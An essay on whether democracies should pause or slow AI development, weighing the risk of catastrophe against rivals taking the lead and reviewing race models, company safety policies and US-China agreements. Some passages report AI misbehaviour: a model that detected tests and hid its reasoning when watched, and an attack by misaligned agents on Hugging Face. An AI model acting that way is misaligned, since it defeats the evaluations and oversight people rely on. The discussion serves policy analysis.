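Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, defend the stranger objection that safety measures may be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. A friend who cares about her should refuse, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up might kill her.

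The argument about AI has the same structure. Its premises are that a serious failure will happen sooner or later, that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and that safety measures postpone the first one until AI is more powerful. If all three are true, adding safety measures makes things worse. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because locking a door, for example, doesn't make later burglaries more dangerous.

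One reply is that good enough safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. Suppose that without a certain measure a system would fail and do damage of 10, and that with the measure any failure would come later and do damage of 40. The measure would still be worth having if it gave the system more than a 75 per cent chance of never failing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can keep achieving this as the stakes rise. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety takes ever finer control, while almost any random use of great power does damage. They add that even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, one brief lapse when the stakes are high could cause a severe failure.

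Another reply is that the climber might learn from falling. The paper answers that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every later one. This seems hasty, because a climber who has broken her ankle may check the rock more carefully or take up another sport. The paper admits in a footnote that it has no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing.

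It would be irresponsible to act on the argument by leaving out safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Officials who chose to allow an early failure would be letting at least that many people die, based on a guess that the survivors would learn enough from it.

The argument is more useful as a warning about safety measures that hide a fault without fixing it. A company whose models sometimes deceive users could find out why, or it could add a filter that blocks the deceptive answers it can detect. The filter makes the product safer today, but it also removes the visible failures that would have made the problem apparent to everyone, and the company can then build a more powerful model with the same fault.

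If developers pause and hold a system's power constant while they study it, a later failure is no worse than a failure now. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

### Stopping, learning and resuming

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the central difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change has become slow and expensive. Because Collingridge shared Popper's view that people will often be wrong, he advised them to prefer decisions whose errors would show up quickly and cost little to correct.

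Under this advice, going ahead in a more reversible way is sometimes better than waiting. A developer could sell access to a model that stays on its own computers instead of publishing the weights. Suppose this yields 8 a year instead of 10, and the developer could switch off an unsafe model soon enough to limit the loss to 100. Even at a 2 per cent risk, releasing the model this way now would be worth about 13.7, more than twice the value of waiting for the test. This result holds only if the developer would notice the danger in time and the model couldn't prevent anyone from switching it off.

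Where only a pause is safe enough, Collingridge's advice applies to the pause too. To be cautious, a government has to be able to stop a project, learn while it is stopped, and let it resume. Few governments do all three well, but biologists did all three with their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA.

Autocracies are often quick to stop things. In January 2020 the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, overnight. Elected governments can act fast too, as New Zealand did when it closed its borders that March. But they usually need a law that lets them act, and companies can fight that law in court or lobby against it. The AI companies that paused in the summer of 2026 did so voluntarily. Competition makes that choice harder, and Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

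An autocracy's speed is an advantage only when the ruler wants to stop a dangerous project. If the project is the ruler's own, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was, nobody else may be able to halt it.

The clearest advantage of open societies is that they can learn during a pause. A pause is useful only if researchers can study the danger, publish bad news and dispute the official explanation. Weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, the city's police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness. Closed regimes can also discover a danger and still fail to deal with it. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina nuclear plant showed Soviet engineers that inserting a reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power. They had not fixed this design fault when it contributed to the Chernobyl disaster three years later.

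Freedom to criticise makes learning more likely, but it doesn't make anyone listen. NASA had engineers who were free to speak in 1986, and it launched *Challenger* anyway. A badly designed pause can also prevent learning in a free country. If researchers need access to the most capable models to make them safe, a law that bans everyone from training or running them could leave researchers knowing little more after five years than they did at the start.

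Resuming after a pause gets the least attention. The Chinese government kept strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022, after public protests. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. New Zealand had given two doses to about 90 per cent of people aged 12 and over by the end of 2021, and it reopened its borders in stages the following year. New Zealand is small, rich and remote, so the comparison doesn't prove much about democracy, but its government used the delay much better than China's did.

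Democracies can also find it hard to resume an activity they have paused. After Fukushima, Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012 and stricter standards in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. Germany also began closing reactors after the accident and shut its last three in April 2023. Operators have been dismantling them, so a later government that regretted the decision would probably have to build new ones. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad's similar point that precautions can be irreversible too, since someone who spends money on pollution control and then learns that the damage is low can't quickly undo the investment.

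If a ban on AI turned out to be wrong and nobody could lift it, the ban would itself be an irreversible mistake. This could happen even without a tyrant. Suppose ten countries agree to a ban that they can end only by unanimous vote. Once the technology is safe, each country independently has an 80 per cent chance of recognising this. The chance that all ten would agree to end the ban is about 11 per cent. If six votes were enough, the chance of ending it would be about 97 per cent, but a majority could then also end it too early.

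An expiry date makes it harder for a ban to last by accident, because someone has to argue for it again and present what researchers have learned since the last vote. An expiry date also gives developers a reason to wait out the pause and lobby against renewal. A legislature could weaken that incentive by stating at the start which test results would justify letting developers resume.

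## When rivals will not wait

A pause is useful only if nobody else uses the time to get ahead. If the rival is an autocracy, and advanced AI turns out to be as powerful as its developers expect, a democracy that pauses to avoid one irreversible mistake, building a misaligned AI, may bring about another by falling under rulers its people can't remove. Many people who worry about AI oppose a slowdown for this reason.

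### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this argument its best-known form in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons.

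A dictator with that lead could conquer other countries and, with robot police and soldiers, stay in power at home permanently. Aschenbrenner says his fear of this rests on more than a belief that democratic values are better. He believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he would rather trust "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". His case for winning the race therefore applies a version of the error-correction argument to the whole world.

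He also thinks the United States needs a long lead. If it were only two months ahead, it would rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear of China, whereas a two-year lead would give it time to stop for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He calls an international treaty "fanciful" because any party could break it with a secret crash programme, and a few months' advantage might then decide the outcome. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the benefits of AI in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

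Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait while the United States approaches the power to destroy its nuclear deterrent. He admits that the incentives to strike first will be tremendous. A longer lead allows more safety work, but it also gives the country behind more reason to sabotage the leading country's data centres. If the United States did win, no outside power could correct its mistakes. Aschenbrenner hopes its leaders would resist the "terrible temptation" to crush all opposition, but Popper wanted institutions that would not depend on such restraint.

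Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is also weaker than he suggests. He says that the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons by offering help with peaceful uses, backed by its military power, and that no other approach has been shown to work. But when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and was one of the treaty's sponsors. The episode is at least as good evidence for agreements between rivals who can destroy each other as it is for dominance by one of them.

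### Weighing two final outcomes

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe and *q* the chance of permanent autocratic rule. A 1 after either letter means that the democracies race, and a 0 means that they slow down. Let λ be how bad permanent autocracy is relative to catastrophe, so that λ is 1 if they are equally bad. The expected loss is p1 + λq1 from racing and p0 + λq0 from slowing down, so racing is better only if

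λ(q0 − q1) > p1 − p0

In an invented example, racing carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of permanent autocracy. Slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent but raises the chance of autocracy to 8 per cent. Both differences are six points, so racing is better only if λ exceeds 1. If the two sides agreed to a verified slowdown, and this cut the chance of autocracy (q0) to 3 per cent, racing would be better only if λ exceeded 6.

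| What happens if the democracies slow down | p0 | q0 | Racing is better only if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autocracy often overtakes them | 4% | 8% | 1 |
| It overtakes them with AI that is nearly as dangerous | 9% | 8% | 0.17 |
| They usually keep their lead anyway | 4% | 5% | 2 |
| Both sides slow down and can verify it | 4% | 3% | 6 |

The second row is the most favourable to racing. If the rival presses on with an equally unsafe system, American restraint reduces the danger by only one point, and even someone who thinks permanent autocracy is a fifth as bad as catastrophe should race.

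People will disagree about λ, and no forecast can settle the disagreement. Someone who cared only about keeping the ability to correct mistakes would set it at 1, because permanent autocracy and catastrophe both destroy that ability. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a lower value seems right, since people under a permanent autocracy could still fall in love and raise children. A regime that used AI to torture dissidents forever might justify a higher value. To choose racing over a verified slowdown, someone would have to think permanent autocracy more than six times as bad as catastrophe, which is hard to believe of any regime that has existed so far.

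The formula must also include the risk of a domestic autocrat, since a race might give a president or a company director both an AI army and an excuse to use it. If this risk added two points to q1, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1 to 1.5. The formula leaves out the ordinary benefits that a slowdown would postpone, such as new medicines.

### How a race changes the odds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models why competitors cut corners on safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's chosen safety level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind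 who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can narrowly win by choosing *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will hold back as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

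With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Doubling the lead would cut this to 50 per cent, and so would halving the enmity. In the model, diplomacy that made each side less afraid of the other's victory would therefore reduce the risk just as well as a larger lead, though Aschenbrenner puts nearly all his hope in the lead.

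With more teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller. The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

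Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. In the left-hand column, teams don't even know their own skill, so they can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Openness about progress can therefore make the race more dangerous. The model doesn't cover letting outsiders inspect each team's precautions, which could give rivals a reason to trust one another.

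It also assumes that there is a single winner and that teams never learn from accidents. A newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, allows for uncertainty about whether there is a prize, and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, this produces four possible situations. Both players may prefer to pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up.

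According to the article, Subversion ends when the trailing player comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If so, showing Chinese officials evidence of accidents could do more to end it than restricting China's chip supply. But the gap between the players is one of the model's four parameters, so a chip shortage would probably matter if it made the gap too wide to close.

### Whether anyone spends the lead

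Aschenbrenner's argument fails if the leader keeps racing however large its lead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for the project, but it continued at full speed even after American intelligence had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience.

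AI companies have made their caution depend on their competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. OpenAI's framework now allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

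These policies partly support Aschenbrenner, since both companies in effect say they can't risk being careful when a rival is close behind. But the policies don't commit a company that is well ahead to using its lead to improve safety.

OpenAI did give up some of its lead in the summer of 2026, when it held up its largest training run for several weeks. Rodriguez calls this admirable but says the tests that followed were worrying. About half the time, the new model, GPT-6 Astra, detected that it was being tested. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they still couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

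A country's lead is also different from a company's. The United States could be a year ahead of China while its two best companies were a few weeks apart, and those companies would then behave like the close rivals in the race model. A national lead improves safety only if something stops domestic companies from using it up by racing each other.

### What changed Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a case much like Aschenbrenner's in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop.

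He proposed denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. The delay would hold autocracies back for a few years, in his view, and give democracies time to build AI more carefully while industry standards and regulation restrained the companies at home. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he worried might use AI to seize power, but he ranked democratic governments second and AI companies fourth. He argued that democracies needed AI to defend themselves, much as a body needs an immune system, though an immune system can also attack the body.

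Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much about the danger. The criticism is a little harsh, since Amodei did support regulation and chip controls. But he treated the speed of the democracies as more or less fixed and sought safety by slowing the autocracies.

By September Amodei wanted the democracies to slow down too. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but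 more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He also changed his mind about what a delay could achieve. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Current models show how alignment succeeds and fails, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the formula, he came to believe that racing was more dangerous than he had thought and that slowing down would remove more of the danger.

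His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements might otherwise break the law. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

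The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft. In May, Anthropic had also argued that democracies must lead in AI, while conceding that Chinese companies' models were not far behind. In November, Amodei (2026) again called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and proposed legislation to require independent testing and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

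He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than the one Anthropic dropped in February, which applied if the company's own safeguards fell short.

Under the plan, the United States would slow down and widen its lead at the same time, which The New Indian Express calls an unresolved tension. The two aims don't strictly conflict, since a country can hold its rival back and then use some of the advantage to be careful, but they may conflict in a negotiation. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a grave danger. The letter cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them, though the study didn't test how political leaders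 respond.

### How much ground a slowdown would lose

Aschenbrenner and Amodei's January essay both assume that a rival will keep moving at its own speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, judging by release dates. That lead is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two-month scenario than to his two-year one, and the six-month stop he suggests would use up nearly all of it.

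But Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They can also buy older training data more cheaply and copy proven methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

If American companies kept their new models private for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the gap between them might hardly change. Delaying release would not slow the American companies' own development, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model inside a company.

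Limits on computing power would go further, and they might cost less of the lead than they seem to. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk reports an estimate that this alone should be worth about 13 months. Sixteen is two doubled three times, so on a rough reckoning each halving of the American advantage would cost a little over three months. American companies could give up half of their computing power and still have most of that part of their lead. (The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives a smaller ratio, with 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but that compares whole countries.)

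These estimates are uncertain, and they depend on copying that American companies are trying to stop. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, China will fall further behind, but its progress will also depend less on American releases, so any further American delay would use up more of the lead than it would if copying continued.

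If China partly slows down when the United States does, q0 in the formula may be closer to 5 per cent than to 8. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might be able to regulate its companies without an agreement. That seems reasonable for a delay of several months, but less convincing for a slowdown of several years, during which Chinese companies could build better chips and find their own methods.

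### The calls to slow down, and the refusals

By the end of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies were signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter that asks the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI development. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* counts more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common and saying that international coordination should be a top priority for governments.

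In the summer of 2026, many of the people setting the pace of AI development wanted it to slow down. In April, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, had asked why coordination was so difficult when several of the people racing said themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Within two days of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Each still had reason to fear that a rival, or China, would keep going, and none of them could make the others stop.

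President Trump refused to help them. He called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, according to The New Indian Express, and said "whoever wins AI, wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. On 26 September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026).

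These statements can make a race harder to stop. A Chinese official who hears that the winner takes everything has more reason to expect the Americans to cheat on any deal. In the race model, making them is equivalent to announcing an enmity close to 1.

Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Amodei said recommended steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. But Amodei was still asking for limits on speed in November.

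This is mixed evidence for the error-correction argument's fourth premise, that voters and the governments they elect can change what developers do. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. They can press this view through elections, newspapers and a legislature. But an elected president rejected a slowdown that most of the public and many developers wanted, and the slowdowns that did happen were the companies' own choice.

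The Dossier makes the serious objection that nobody could verify a slowdown agreement with China, so it "slows down exactly one country". It compares the letter with the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised early cuts in emissions while China's could keep rising until about 2030. It also objects that a slowdown would delay treatments for patients with advanced cancer. Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic from the other side in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic says it competes so that others will copy its safety practices, but he argues that competing also encourages them to race.

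### What China has said and done

The claim that an autocracy would never slow down needs evidence, and official Chinese statements give some reason to doubt it. In October 2023 the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI must always remain under human control. A month later China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The AI Safety Governance Framework (2024), from a Chinese national standards committee, goes further and lists the risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

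Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China has also reached one limited agreement with the United States. In November 2024, as The Korea Times notes, the two countries agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions about nuclear weapons.

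Statements of caution are easy to make, and some of China's caution serves the Communist Party as much as the public. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. Beijing can therefore hold up an AI product when it wants to, but it might not stop a politically obedient model that was liable to escape.

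The companies' behaviour is less reassuring. ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush to release their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable ones private for months. That could reflect carelessness, or only that a company seven months behind has less powerful models and needs customers more.

Chinese commentators reacted to Amodei's essay with suspicion. The Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, called it an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei did propose technological barriers, so even a Chinese reader who takes the risk seriously could see his plan as a request to stay behind.

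The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced on the 25th a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

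An incident channel might change what each side believes about the danger, even though it doesn't slow anyone down. The KU Leuven model suggests that these beliefs matter most when the player behind would otherwise sprint. If American officials had used such a channel to describe the attack on Hugging Face in detail, their Chinese counterparts could have checked their own companies for the same weakness, and might have become a little less eager to catch up.

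### Agreements that survive some cheating

A stronger agreement would need a way to catch cheats. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because inspectors couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. The arms control talks of the 1970s capped missiles that satellites could count. As The New Indian Express points out, nobody can count a rate of self-improvement like that. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. In *ModelTalk*, a discussion between Schneider, Lambert and Sun, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the AI frontier at all.

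One response is to limit something cruder that inspectors can see. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Violations would be hard to hide, since large data centres need power stations and cooling equipment. The limit would not stop a country from using its existing data centres more efficiently, or from switching them from serving customers to training new models. But if self-improvement needs huge additions of computing power, as the proposal assumes, even this rough limit would delay it.

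An imperfect agreement can still be better than racing. The verified slowdown discussed earlier had a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 3 per cent chance of permanent autocracy. Suppose these rise to 9 and 8 per cent if the autocracy cheats without being caught, because it keeps racing in secret with dangerous AI.

| Chance of undetected cheating | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of permanent autocracy | Racing is better only if λ exceeds |
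|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 6 |
| 20% | 5% | 4% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 1 |
| 100% | 9% | 8% | 0.17 |

On these invented figures, someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should prefer the agreement unless the chance of undetected cheating is above 50 per cent. Critics are right that verification would be imperfect, but their case against the agreement requires that it would fail more often than not. The 50 per cent threshold depends on the other figures. If undetected cheating were almost certain to end in permanent autocracy, even a small chance of it could make the agreement too risky.

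The Toda Peace Institute proposes putting verification under the United Nations and letting an international body certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That could reassure countries outside both camps, though people would need some way to remove the officials who ran that body. The Korea Times notes that the lack of a common benchmark is a more immediate problem. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds beyond which a model needs extra caution, but without a shared benchmark, two governments that agreed to stop at a dangerous level would first have to agree on what that level is.

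An open society is also easier to check than a closed one. If an American company broke an agreement, an employee might tell a newspaper, an embedded evaluator might report it, or a senator might hold a hearing. Chinese officials could learn about much of this from the news. American officials would be far less likely to hear about a secret programme in China, and would have to rely on spies, satellites and whatever inspections the treaty allowed. A democracy's openness makes its promises easier to believe, but it also leaves the democracy more exposed if the other side breaks its own. A deal that both sides could trust would therefore require more inspection in China than in the United States, and Beijing would have to want the slowdown enough to accept that.
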